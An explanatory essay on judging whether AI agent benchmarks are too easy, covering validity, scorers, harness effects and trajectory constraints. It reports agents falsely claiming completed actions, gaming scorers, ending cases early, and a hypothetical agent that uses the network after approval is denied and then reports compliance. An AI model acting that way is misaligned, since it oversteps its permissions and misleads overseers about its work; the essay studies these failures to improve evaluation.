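# How to tell that an agent benchmark is too easy, and what a hard one should achieve: oracle success, a reliable scorer and low baseline success

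## What an agent benchmark measures, and the proposed signs and targets

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, and uses the result to choose its next step. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for agents, with a way to run them and decide which attempts pass. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and other people rely on them to judge what the model can do.

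*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI developer Anthropic, reports that models went from 40% to over 80% in a single year on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real Python projects. By June 2026 the best model scored 95.5%, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' own documents. We can't tell from the score alone whether agents have become very good at repairing software or can pass these tasks without being very good at it.

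### One task from start to finish

OSWorld, a benchmark from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, tests whether agents can operate an ordinary desktop computer. In one of its 361 tasks, the *instruction* comes from an imaginary user who finds the cells of a spreadsheet too big to click on and wants to zoom out a little. The *environment* is a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with the spreadsheet open at 260% magnification. The agent's *tools* are a mouse and keyboard, which it controls by writing short Python programs.

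The *harness* is the code that describes the setup to the model, passes its tool calls to the environment and returns the results. A model by itself only emits text, so testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic points out. Harnesses range from a minimal one, which does little more than correct the format of calls and answers, to a full commercial product with its own file readers, approval procedures and search tools.

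Suppose the agent looks at the screen, clicks on the zoom control, looks again and reports that it has finished. The full record of its messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer is the *trajectory*. The spreadsheet's new zoom level is the *end state*. The *scorer* determines whether the attempt passes. In this task it is a small program that checks only whether the zoom level went down and does not use the trajectory. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld task by task and noticed that an agent could zoom out to a useless 10% and still pass.

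Designers often give a task an oracle solution, a worked example of a valid approach that the agent never sees. It lets them check that the task is solvable. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists an oracle solution as one of four components of each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The other three are the instruction, a sealed-off environment, and a set of tests that serves as the scorer.

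A multiple-choice question needs almost none of this, because the model picks a letter and the scorer compares it with the key. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces the particular difficulties of agent benchmarks to two differences: the setup has many more parts that can go wrong, and the result is an edited file, a changed database or a paragraph of text, which has no simple key. Steps also build on one another, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent's account of its work can also be inaccurate. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight, when success depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

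Chance also affects scores, because the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. An agent with a 75% chance of passing a task on each independent attempt will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Evaluators therefore run each task several times.

### Task validity and outcome validity

For a score to measure an ability, two links have to hold, and Zhu and colleagues give each a name. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability. *Outcome validity* means that a positive verdict truly indicates success. Put together they form a chain:

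agent has the ability ⇔ agent solves the task ⇔ scorer passes the attempt

Task validity is the left-hand link and outcome validity is the right-hand one. If both hold, a pass practically proves that the agent has the ability. Either can fail while the other holds, as an invented example shows.

A benchmark might test whether an agent can apply a shop's refund rules. In one task, a customer wants money back for a kettle bought forty days ago. The rules allow cash refunds for thirty days and store credit after that, so the agent should issue store credit. The scorer passes the attempt if the credit is in the customer's account.

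Now suppose the order record, the first thing any agent opens, contains a field reading "eligible for: store credit". An agent can copy the field into the right form without opening the rules. The credit is real and the scorer correctly finds it, so outcome validity holds. Task validity fails, because an agent can solve the task without being able to apply a refund rule.

Without the field, the agent has to read the rules and count the days. But suppose the designers also swap the scorer for one that searches the agent's closing message for the words "store credit". This scorer passes an agent that writes "I have issued store credit" but does nothing, and fails one that issues the credit but calls it a voucher. Solving the task still requires the ability, so task validity is intact, but now the verdict is wrong. Both versions could show the same inflated score, but the first needs a new task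 and the second needs a new scorer.

Such faults are common. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. Their best-known case also shows that the two kinds of flaw can be hard to tell apart. In τ-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, 38% of the airline tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. On these tasks, the scorer passes any attempt that leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passes 35%.

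Zhu and colleagues introduce this as a failure of task validity and later list it under their checks for outcome validity. Both descriptions are defensible. If solving the task means leaving the database alone, the idle agent did solve it, and the task is at fault. If it means recognising that the rules forbid the request, the idle agent solved nothing, and the scorer was wrong to pass it. Designers can cleanly separate task validity from outcome validity only once they have said exactly what success is.

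Taken literally, task validity is also impossible for any real task to achieve, because every task requires abilities besides the one it tests. Epoch AI found many OSWorld instructions so ambiguous that guessing the intended meaning was by far the hardest part, and an agent with perfect command of the software could fail by guessing wrong. Such ambiguity makes a benchmark too hard, or hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it tests. The "only if" half of the definition, which requires that no agent pass without the ability, is the half that matters when a benchmark may be too easy.

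### Seven warning signs and three targets

In May 2026, Jing Lu published *How to Arbitrarily Increase the Difficulty of Agent Evaluation Sets* on *ML & AI in Action*, a personal site about machine-learning engineering. The post gives a short list of signs of an easy benchmark and a specification for a hard one. Lu argues that a task can have a long prompt and many tools but still require only one obvious tool call followed by one obvious answer. To fix this, Lu proposes putting requirements on the agent's trajectory and scoring them.

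In one of Lu's examples, the agent must refresh a project's external libraries, use an offline method if it is refused network access, and then run the project's tests. The tool results are scripted. The ordinary install command returns a message that approval is required, and the request for approval is denied with a suggestion to use an offline command. The offline command works, and the tests pass. Lu's scorer fails an agent that reports all the right facts at the end but never ran the tests. This is a *trajectory failure*, a breach of a requirement about the steps the agent takes. The task belongs to the permission-handling *facet*, where a facet is one ability that a group of tasks tests. Lu suggests seven facets for coding agents.

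The warning signs, in plain words, are these:

1. Final answers score high, and trajectory failures are rare.
2. Adding a harness lifts the score to nearly perfect.
3. Most failures are slips of form, such as badly formatted output, misspellings or a wrong name for an argument.
4. An agent can pass without reading the results that its tools return along the way.
5. One sequence of actions works for most tasks in a category.
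6. The tasks forbid no tool calls.
7. Nothing turns on the difference between trying again, trying another way and stopping.

For a new and hard benchmark Lu sets three targets:

- A strong model with a minimal harness passes fewer than 40% of the tasks in each facet.
- An oracle agent, which is a script that carries out a known correct solution, passes 100%.
- A deterministic scorer, one that always gives the same verdict on the same recorded attempt, reaches 100%.

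Lu does not spell out what the last percentage counts. It is worth having if it means that the scorer judges every attempt correctly, which is a stronger demand than giving the same verdict twice. Impossible tasks or a faulty scorer could also push a model's score below 40%, and the other two targets are there to rule that out.

These are one practitioner's rules of thumb. Lu surveys earlier benchmarks at some length but offers no experiment to support the signs, and no study supports the 40% figure. Lu says it began as a target for "one small coding-agent suite", but the post doesn't name the model used or report its scores, and it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 40% rather than 25% or 60%.

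Other practitioners agree with parts of the list. Ivan Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, calls the failures in sign 3 "clerical difficulty" in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline that Lu's post draws on. For example, an agent might fail because it put a dollar sign in a field that should hold a bare number. Bercovich objects that such tasks are hard in an uninteresting way, while Lu objects that they become easy as soon as a harness tidies up the output.

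Bercovich wants tasks graded on outcomes, not process, and Anthropic warns that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. Signs 1 and 6 concern the path an agent takes, so they matter only where the requirement on the path is part of the job. A refusal of network access is part of the job, as is the identity check that Anthropic makes compulsory in a sample refund task, but a designer's preference for one text editor over another is not.

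### Three complaints under one name

People use "too easy" to describe at least three different faults, each of which needs its own fix, but Lu treats it as a single fault.

In the best case, models have mastered the ability being tested. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and the differences between them are too small to trust. To measure how close the top scores are, the paper divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error to get a number R, then computes exp(−R²). The result is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap widens. Of 60 text-based benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

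Models can have similar scores without having mastered the task, though, because scores can also cluster at a low level. Even when they cluster near the maximum, Akhtar and colleagues note, the models have solved the task only if the benchmark was valid. If it was, it needs no repair, and the designers can keep the old tasks to check for regressions and write harder ones, as the XLANG Lab did with OSWorld 2.0. The new benchmark's 108 tasks take a skilled human a median of roughly 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI.

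A different complaint is that the task offers a shortcut, so an agent can succeed without the ability that solving it honestly requires. Writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model obtains information that reveals the solution, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the scorer. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, contamination breaks task validity and gaming breaks outcome validity. The fix is to close the gap and rerun the benchmark.

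The remaining complaint is that an agent can do exactly what the instruction asks without needing the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Many people read OSWorld scores as a measure of skill with windows, menus and a mouse. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that in a further 30% an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. One task in the second group asks the agent to fill the blank cells of a table with the value from the cell above, which a short script can do. Epoch AI considers the terminal tasks appropriate for a test of general computer use. The problem is what people claim the score shows, and the designers can change either the tasks or the claim.

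More than one of these complaints can apply to the same benchmark. In R&D World's table, the leading models score about 85% on OSWorld-Verified, the revised edition. If Epoch AI's proportions still hold and a model passes all of the 45% of tasks that need little or no clicking, it must also pass 40 of the other 55 tasks in every hundred, or nearly three quarters, to reach 85%. So some of the score comes from tasks that don't require the ability being tested, but a good deal of it probably comes from real skill.

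Lu's interpretation of high scores leaves out that possibility. Lu concludes that if a strong model scores 95%, the task is probably not testing the intended ability. This follows only if current models lack that ability, which the score cannot show. Finding out requires examining the trajectories, or changing the task so that only an agent with the ability could still pass.

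## Tasks that look hard but require few decisions

An agent can make twenty tool calls without having to choose anything. In *How to Arbitrarily Increase the Difficulty of Agent Evaluation Sets*, Lu therefore treats difficulty as a property of a graph whose nodes are states of the task, such as "the install failed" or "the tests passed", and whose edges are actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The tool's response determines which state comes next. Some actions are valid only after the agent has made a particular observation, and others are traps. The graph of an easy task is nearly a straight line from the request, through one tool call, to the answer.

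*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten purpose-built websites, expresses the same idea more formally. It defines each website as a deterministic Markov decision process, which means the current state and the agent's action together determine the next state.

A node is a decision only if the agent can choose among several actions and the right one depends on something it learned earlier in the task. Any other node just makes the task longer, so counting nodes can overstate how many decisions a task requires.

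### The refund example, branch by branch

Lu gives the example as separate before-and-after pairs that together form a single task. At the start, the agent looks up an order and answers from the record. The customer's message includes the order number and only one tool fits, so the agent has nothing to decide.

Lu then makes the lookup return a temporary timeout, so the agent has to decide whether to retry, use another method or give up. The word "temporary" suggests retrying, and telling the customer that the order can't be found is the wrong choice.

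The retry works, but the record it returns is unverified. The agent has to decide whether the record is good enough to act on, and it should call a verification tool. This decision is easier to miss, because the agent already has what it was looking for and could carry on without checking.

The agent also needs the refund policy, and the policy tool requires an argument that isn't in the customer's message. The order record contains the token "retry-window-014", and the tool accepts only "014". There is only one path to follow, but the agent has to work out which part of this earlier result to pass to the tool before it can continue.

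Finally, the policy forbids cash refunds. The agent has one tool for issuing a refund and another for offering store credit, and it has to let the policy settle which one to use. Calling the refund tool fails the attempt. The full path now looks like this:

```
look up order             → temporary timeout
look up order again       → unverified record, token "retry-window-014"
verify record             → verified
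get policy, window "014"  → cash refund forbidden
offer store credit        → success
answer the customer
```

This looks much harder than the first version, but a script of a few lines could pass it because the tool results, and therefore the right sequence of actions, never vary. The agent has to make decisions only if it doesn't know in advance which task it is in, so other tasks in the category must create that uncertainty. Some orders should have a timeout that never clears, and some should come with a policy that allows cash.

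Suppose that three steps in a category of tasks can each go one of two ways, independently and equally often, and that a wrong action at any of them fails the task. There are then 2³ = 8 correct paths, and no fixed sequence of actions can pass more than one task in eight. Without this variation, a single sequence would pass every task, no matter how many steps the tasks had. If one of the steps is deciding whether to verify a record, the task must also penalize verifying a record that is already verified. Otherwise an agent that always verifies will pass either way, and the step will not require a decision.

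Lu argues that a task variant produced in bulk doesn't give the agent a new problem if it only renames a file from `cache.py` to `payment.py`, but does if it replaces a temporary failure with a denied approval.

### When one sequence solves most tasks

You can test for this sign by writing one fixed playbook for each category, running it on every task in that category and counting how many it passes. Unlike the author of an oracle agent, the playbook's author is allowed to know the category but not the specific task.

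In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) built such playbooks for a benchmark of security investigations. Their simulator produces the records of an invented company, in one case with over 300 employees and 600,000 logged events, and hides one of 74 kinds of attack among them. The agent gets a brief alert and has to find out what happened. The playbooks, which the paper calls "golden workflows", cover account takeover (13 steps), phishing (19), malware (14) and data loss (15), and the source of the alert determines which one runs. A step can use earlier results, for instance by looking up every outside address in the sign-in log, but fixed rules choose which results it uses. A single call to a language model then turns the evidence into a report. Because a model writes the playbook's report, any advantage the agents have should come mostly from how they investigate.

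Amouyal and colleagues report that the agents significantly outperform the playbooks, and conclude that rule-following automation is not enough for these tasks. The agents, all running on GPT-5.5, reported 91–96% of the expected findings. They named 82–88% of the attackers' addresses, domains and other identifying marks, and 61–72% of the marks they named were correct. But the paper gives no scores for the playbooks, so it's impossible to tell how much the agents gained from choosing their own queries.

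A script with no language model nearly matched two leading models on ComtradeBench, where an agent downloads trade records page by page from an unreliable data service, removes the duplicates and submits the rest. The script scored 96.8 out of 100, and the models each averaged 97.5. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report these scores in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, an audit of their own benchmark.

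The harness itself retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, whichever model was attached. The scorer was also faulty, since it checked the form of the submission and not the data, but correcting the scorer alone made no difference. On one task that the team ran five times per model, all seven models submitted identical, correct data. When the team left decisions about retries, paging, duplicates and submission to the models and scored the data properly, four models still got a perfect 1.0, one got 0.4 and two got zero.

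When a fixed playbook scores high on a benchmark, passing is no evidence that an agent makes good decisions, so the useful measure is the agent's margin over the playbook. The benchmark may still be realistic, because much real work is routine. Tasks with a fixed order of steps can also require hard thinking within each step. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of software-repair tasks with SWE-agent, a harness that lets the model choose its next step, and 38.8% with Agentless, which leads it through set stages. The hard part of those tasks was finding and writing each repair, which the model still had to do with Agentless, rather than choosing what to do next.

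### When trying again, trying another way and stopping are all the same

To check that a benchmark requires an agent to choose how to respond to errors, designers can write tasks in sets of three that are identical up to an error message. In the first task, the error is temporary and the agent should try again. In the second, the error is permanent, but the message names an alternative that the agent should use. In the third, nothing will work and the agent should say so. Designers then run three simple scripts on all the tasks: one always tries again, one always uses the alternative, and one always reports that the task can't be done. Each script should pass about a third of the tasks. If the script that always tries again passes 90%, hardly any of the tasks require a different response.

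Zhang and colleagues recommend a check of this kind before any model runs, and they found out the hard way why it's needed. In one version of ComtradeBench, the model had a single decision to make: after a fault, retry the page or skip it. In 120 runs no model ever skipped. They express the requirement in two conditions, where A is the action the agent chooses and Y is its score:

Var(A) > 0 and E[Y | A = a₁] ≠ E[Y | A = a₂]

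A branch in a task tests a decision only if agents sometimes choose differently there and the choice changes the expected score. Running more tasks won't fix a branch that fails either condition. After the team limited the number of requests an agent could make, so that each retry used up part of the limit, models skipped instead of retrying in 38 of 120 runs.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) uses a finer version of the same test, with pairs of cases that differ only by an edit to the agent's last observation. An agent that is really deciding should change its action if the edit is relevant to the next step and keep it if the edit is irrelevant.

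Stopping is the hardest of the three responses to test fairly. In Lu's example, two different searches find nothing, repeating the second is a trap, and the right answer is that the information is unavailable. But an agent that tries a third, sensibly different search hasn't obviously done anything wrong. The stopping point is only the designer's preference unless the instruction or the tool results make clear that further searching is pointless.

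### When most failures are errors of form

Bercovich contrasts clerical difficulty with *conceptual* difficulty, which lies in finding an approach, working out what has gone wrong and thinking the problem through before acting. In a conceptually difficult task that Bercovich wrote for Terminal-Bench, the agent gets only a few lines of instructions to install Windows XP on a simulated computer. But the installer stops and waits for a mouse click whenever it lacks a setting. The agent has to rebuild the installation disc with a file that supplies every setting in advance, then use the growth of the virtual disk to judge when the installation has finished.

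In a clerical task, much of the instruction describes the format of the answer. An agent can solve the problem and still fail because it put a list inside a labelled object when the scorer accepts only the bare list.

The boundary is less clear than this suggests. The answer file for Windows XP holds dozens of settings, and the clerical mistake of omitting one can make the attempt fail. But the missing setting stops a real installer, while a mistake in the labelled list affects only the score.

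Designers can measure how much of the difficulty comes from formatting by correcting only the formatting of failed attempts and scoring them again. If 65 of 100 attempts fail and 60 of those pass after the correction, the benchmark mainly tests formatting. This method works for final answers, but a badly formatted tool call partway through an attempt affects everything after it, so designers have to rerun the task and correct such calls as they occur.

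One objection is that formatting matters in real use, since a dollar sign in a number field can cause serious problems if another program has to read the answer. Bercovich agrees that models should get formatting right every time, and argues only that Terminal-Bench is meant to test something else. It seems to me that this argument only limits what the score can be said to measure, so a benchmark can still test formatting if it does so separately.

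In ComtradeBench, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored zero on every task when they had to do everything themselves. Llama fetched data but submitted an empty set, and Qwen never made a valid submission. When the harness handled the paging and the final file, Llama's runs recovered about 83% of the records. An empty submission is still a failure for the user, but Llama's zero doesn't measure how well it copes with an unreliable data service.

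### When a minimal harness lifts the score to near-perfect

Lu recommends reporting scores with both a raw harness, which passes on exactly what the model wrote, and a minimal harness. Lu's minimal harness corrects wrong argument names, turns plain-English tool requests into proper calls, returns clear error messages and fills in fields of the final answer from the trajectory. If this raises the score to 1.0, Lu concludes that the tasks were probably testing formatting and spelling.

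If a model scores 0.35 without a harness and 0.98 with one on a hypothetical 100-task benchmark, the designers should first test the gap by rerunning each setup unchanged, because some task outcomes will change by chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, did this for seven models and three widely used harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. They calculate that a test with so few tasks would detect a real 13-point difference only about half the time.

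A gap of 63 points is far beyond that. It proves that the harness does something that decides the outcome of most tasks, but not what it is. The harness may be correcting formatting mistakes, as Lu assumes. It may also be doing part of the task. In Lu's permission example, the expected answer includes fields for how the approval request ended and which tests ran. A harness that fills these in from the trajectory will produce a correct report even if the agent misremembered both. This is harmless if the benchmark tests only the agent's actions, but it invalidates any test of whether the agent reports its work accurately.

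Switching on the harness's functions one at a time helps to show how much of the gain in score comes from correcting the agent's requests and how much from writing its answers. Suppose that correcting argument names raises the score from 0.35 to 0.60, converting plain-English requests raises it to 0.70, and filling in answer fields raises it to 0.98. Then 28 of the 63 points gained come from the harness writing the answer. The exact split depends on the order, because an attempt that needs two repairs is credited to whichever is switched on last.

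The gap also doesn't prove that the tasks are easy. A benchmark on which the model goes from 0.95 to 0.98 has almost no gap, yet it leaves just as little room to compare strong models. A score of 0.98 doesn't prove that the tasks need few decisions either, since a model that had to make many decisions and made them all well would get the same score. Running the playbook inside the same harness would distinguish these two cases. If the playbook also scores about 0.98, the tasks require almost no decisions from the model, but if it scores 0.15, the model was making decisions and getting them right.

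Another objection is that a harness may reveal ability that a poor setup had hidden. For example, CORE-Bench tests whether agents can rerun the code behind scientific papers and answer questions about the results. Its maintainers at Princeton measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% with their own harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the same model scored 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and 95% after the maintainers corrected grading errors and removed a task that had become impossible.

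Claude Code is a full product, so this result doesn't test Lu's minimal harness. But there is no sign that Claude Code contained the answers, and the most natural reading is that the model could do the work all along. The maintainers weren't sure why the harness mattered so much. An older model, Opus 4.1, scored almost 10 points higher with their harness than with Claude Code.

Liu and Han found a clearer cause when Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in a harness called OpenCode. In 34 attempts, the model's response hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue, whereas Claude Code did. All but one of those attempts failed. Being cut off has little to do with repairing software, so the lower score probably understates the model's ability.

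These cases weaken Lu's inference that a large gap means a benchmark is easy. The practical warning still holds, because if an ordinary harness brings the score to 95% or more, the benchmark has little left to measure, whatever the reason.

### When the added branches are arbitrary

Lu's remedy for an easy benchmark is to add branches, which according to the paper's title can go on without limit. But a branch can be as artificial as a fussy output format. In the refund example, the timeout and the ban on cash refunds occur in real shops. The derived argument is harder to defend, because there is no evident reason for a refund policy to depend on three digits from a retry token. If the tool's description explains the rule, the agent is doing clerical work. Otherwise, it has to guess what the designer intended.

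Bercovich would also cut limits on an agent's permissions, saying they make a task hard "in uninteresting ways", and prefers to give the agent unrestricted access. Lu, by contrast, routinely uses denied approvals to add difficulty. The right choice depends on the job, because a refusal is a fair test for an agent that will work in a company but only an obstacle in a test of debugging. Bercovich does not object to setbacks in general. The shorter guide on Terminal-Bench's website, *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, calls for tasks that force an agent to recover when its first approach fails.

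Making a task larger does not necessarily make it much harder. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of events in their simulated company, one of their agents still reported 92% of the expected findings, and the share of its identifying marks that were correct fell only from 69% to 65%. *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for making existing tasks harder automatically. A judge compares the solutions to the old and new tasks and estimates which contains the bigger obstacle for an equally capable solver, such as the need for a new insight. This is closer to what Bercovich means by conceptual difficulty, but the result depends on the judge.

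Designers can also find harder problems instead of adding branches to easy ones. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 new tasks, which domain experts reviewed to check that they were realistic and that the instructions matched the scorer. Claude Fable 5 scores 33.8% on it, compared with 83.8% on version 2.1.

Long chains of branches also lower scores even when every branch is easy. If an agent gets each branch right 95% of the time, independently, and can't recover from a mistake, it will pass a task with 18 branches only about 40% of the time (0.95¹⁸). Staying reliable over a long task is valuable, but it's a different ability from making a difficult decision well. A task with a single branch that the agent gets right 40% of the time would produce the same score, so designers need to record the success rate at each branch as well as for the whole task.

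## High final-answer scores and rare trajectory failures

The first warning sign on Lu's list is a high final-answer score with rare trajectory failures. The score is the share of attempts that end with the right answer or end state, whatever path the agent took. A high or low score can occur with rare or frequent trajectory failures, and any of these four combinations can reflect the agent, the benchmark or both.

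| Final-answer score | Trajectory failures | If the agent is the reason | If the benchmark is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Rare | It does the work properly | Nothing on the path can go wrong, or the scorer doesn't check the path |
| High | Common | It gets results by breaking rules | The rules forbid reasonable routes |
| Low | Rare | It is careful but can't finish, or it stops early | The scorer rejects good answers |
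| Low | Common | It can neither finish nor keep to the rules | The instructions are unclear or the tools are broken |

High final-answer scores with common trajectory failures are easy to find. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The agents got the customer the right result in 69% of 840 runs, but they also met every procedural requirement in only 14%. In one task, an agent can correctly file a customer's dispute over a bank payment and still fail because it never mentions that the bank also needs the complaint in writing, which US rules require the bank to say. The filed dispute looks the same whether or not the agent mentions this.

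When an agent's score is low, rare trajectory failures can make it look better than it is. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 real cases in which an advocate helps a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker and then ordering it. Of the 1,053 runs that missed a required outcome, 71% ended because the agent declared the case finished while required work was still open. An agent that stops before it needs the patient's consent can't fail to ask for it. The failure rate is therefore informative only when measured over runs that got far enough for the rule to apply.

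When an agent has a low final-answer score and frequent trajectory failures, one of those failures may be a false report of what it did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 616 of them (36%), the agent told the customer that it had done something it hadn't. These attempts fail because τ²-bench checks the database. A scorer that read only the closing message could easily have passed them, and the same behaviour would have produced a high final-answer score.

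### Why trajectory failures may be rare

A high score with rare failures has three possible explanations. One is that the agent is competent, and another is that the benchmark makes failures along the way impossible. In the default mode of *CXBench*, the software around the agent submits a form only after the customer has confirmed its contents. No agent can submit an unconfirmed form, so a perfect record on that rule is not evidence of competence. Yu and colleagues also provide a mode in which the agent has the submission tool and must get the confirmation itself.

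Trajectory failures may also seem rare because the scorer doesn't check for them. *BABA-Bench* has 134 rules of conduct that require a judgement about the transcript, but Vasudevan and colleagues leave all of them out of the grade, so an agent could break every one and still get a perfect score.

Designers can start to separate these explanations by counting the enforceable constraints in each task, meaning those that an agent can break and whose violation the scorer can detect. If a task has none, the scorer cannot record a trajectory failure, so the absence of failures is not evidence that the agent behaved well.

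The next step is to test the count by changing a correct trajectory so that it breaks exactly one constraint, then giving it to the scorer. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) does this on a simulated customer-support desk. A program edits one step of an oracle agent's run and replays the edited run, so the later tool results are genuine. In one edit, the agent issues a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. For a full-price refund, the amount paid and the reply to the customer are the same as in the correct run. The simulated desk allows the payment because a real payment system would too.

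The scorer in that study has eight rules. It caught every example of four kinds of fault but missed every example of the other two. In one, the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. In the other, it added an invented promise to its reply. An agent could have made such promises to every customer without the scorer recording a trajectory failure. When a broken trajectory passes, this points to either a missing rule or an error in the code that checks a rule.

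A scorer that checks only the end state can miss many faults. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can program the rules of a game. An end-state scorer passed 236 of 666 deliberately faulty versions of correct programs, including at least one on 34 of the 36 tasks. The scorer missed faults in what happened while the game ran, rather than in the agent's own steps, but the same lesson applies to scoring those steps. Testing a scorer only on correct solutions won't reveal these gaps, because correct programs pass whether or not the gaps exist.

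A scorer that rejected every trajectory that differs from the oracle's would catch all the broken ones, but it would also reject valid alternatives. Designers therefore need to test the scorer on valid alternatives too, as *GameLogicBench* does with altered programs that still behave correctly. The risk is smaller if the scorer doesn't compare trajectories with a fixed sequence. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that manage digital ownership tokens. When a request can be carried out, its scorer checks that the goal holds at the end and that the agent broke no constraint on the way, so more than one route can pass.

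If a benchmark passes these tests, a low failure rate reflects the agents' behavior. It still may not show much ability, because some rules are too easy to keep. For example, a ban on deleting the customer database is enforceable, but an agent handling a refund has no reason to delete it. Running other models on the same tasks helps show whether the rules are too easy. In *BABA-Bench*, 14% of GPT-5.6 Terra's otherwise successful runs broke a rule, compared with 40% of Kimi K3's, so models evidently differ in their ability to keep those rules. The number of attempts also matters, because an agent that breaks a rule 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent attempts without a breach (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048).

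Lu advises adding trajectory constraints when any of the warning signs appears. This is a good remedy if the benchmark had none. If the scorer was missing breaches of existing constraints, the designers should fix the scorer first. If the agent was simply competent, new constraints are useful only if the real job has them.

### A correct answer after a refusal

Lu's dependency-installation task, in which the user asks for a refresh of a project's external libraries and allows an offline fallback if network approval is denied, has several constraints to count. The commands in the script belong to npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript:

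```
run "npm install"          → network approval required
request network approval   → denied; fallback: "npm ci --offline"
run "npm ci --offline"     → completed
run tests with "npm test"  → passed
report the result
```

The scorer requires all four calls with those arguments, and a change of command after the first error. It also compares the agent's report with five expected fields, including the command used, the tests run and a statement that the agent respected the refusal.

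Now suppose the agent downloads the packages after the refusal, using a program that the sandbox doesn't block. It puts them in npm's local store and runs the offline command successfully. The tests pass, and the report matches all five expected fields. A scorer that checked only the answer and the end state would pass this attempt, even though the agent used the network after being told not to.

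Lu's scorer would also pass this attempt, because all four required calls are present, the command changed after the error, and the published version of the task lists no forbidden calls. Lu counts the lack of forbidden calls as a warning sign. The general task template has a place for them, so the task could easily be changed to fail any attempt that contacts the network after the refusal. The sandbox's network log is better evidence of such contact than command names, because many programs can download a file.

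The scripted environment also needs fixing. If it returns an error for every command outside the script, the forbidden download will always fail. The scorer can still count attempts, but no agent will see a case where breaking the rule works.

### Skipping a call that the script expects

A harder case is an agent that looks at the project, finds the packages in the local store and installs them offline without ever using the network or asking for approval. It then runs the tests, which pass, and reports exactly what it did.

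Lu's scorer fails this attempt because the ordinary install and the approval request are missing. An honest report would also fail, because one of the expected fields states that the network install was denied. Nobody denied it, so the agent could match that field only by inventing a denial.

Whether the agent should fail depends on what the user meant by "refresh". If the user wanted newer versions of the libraries, the offline install was second best, and the agent should have asked for access because it couldn't know that the answer would be no. The wording somewhat supports this reading, since it offers the fallback only if access is denied. But if the user just wanted the libraries installed and working, the agent didn't need the network. Lu writes in describing the permission facet that an agent should "request approval only when needed", and by that standard the agent behaved better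 than the oracle by skipping the request.

Scorers that require a sequence of calls can make this mistake often. Mohammadi added such a rule to catch agents that reread the order instead of the policy. The rule caught all 50 examples and raised no false alarms on the oracle's runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that had broken none of the other eight rules. The oracle's runs could not have exposed the problem, because the oracle always follows the sequence.

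Changing the situation is a better way to make the choice of route matter. In a second version of the installation task, with the same instruction, the user would grant network access and the local store would hold only outdated libraries. The scorer would check which versions were installed at the end. An agent that went straight to the local store would fail, and one that got the right versions in an unforeseen but permitted way would pass. The instruction would still have to make clear that the user wants newer versions.

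Wang and colleagues build many of their tasks in such pairs. They accept a pair only if the correct trajectory for each version fails on the other, and an agent gets credit only if it solves both versions. The best of 15 models solved 42 of 45 pairs and the worst solved one.

### How often successful attempts break rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call an attempt a *corrupt success* if it reaches the correct end state but violates the procedure. Their study, published in March 2026, tested three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 read every transcript together with the policy and judged whether the agent acted within the policy, described the policy correctly, had done what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. An attempt counted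 as clean only if it passed all six checks and τ-bench's own.

| Model | Shop: success | Shop: clean success | Airline: success | Airline: clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

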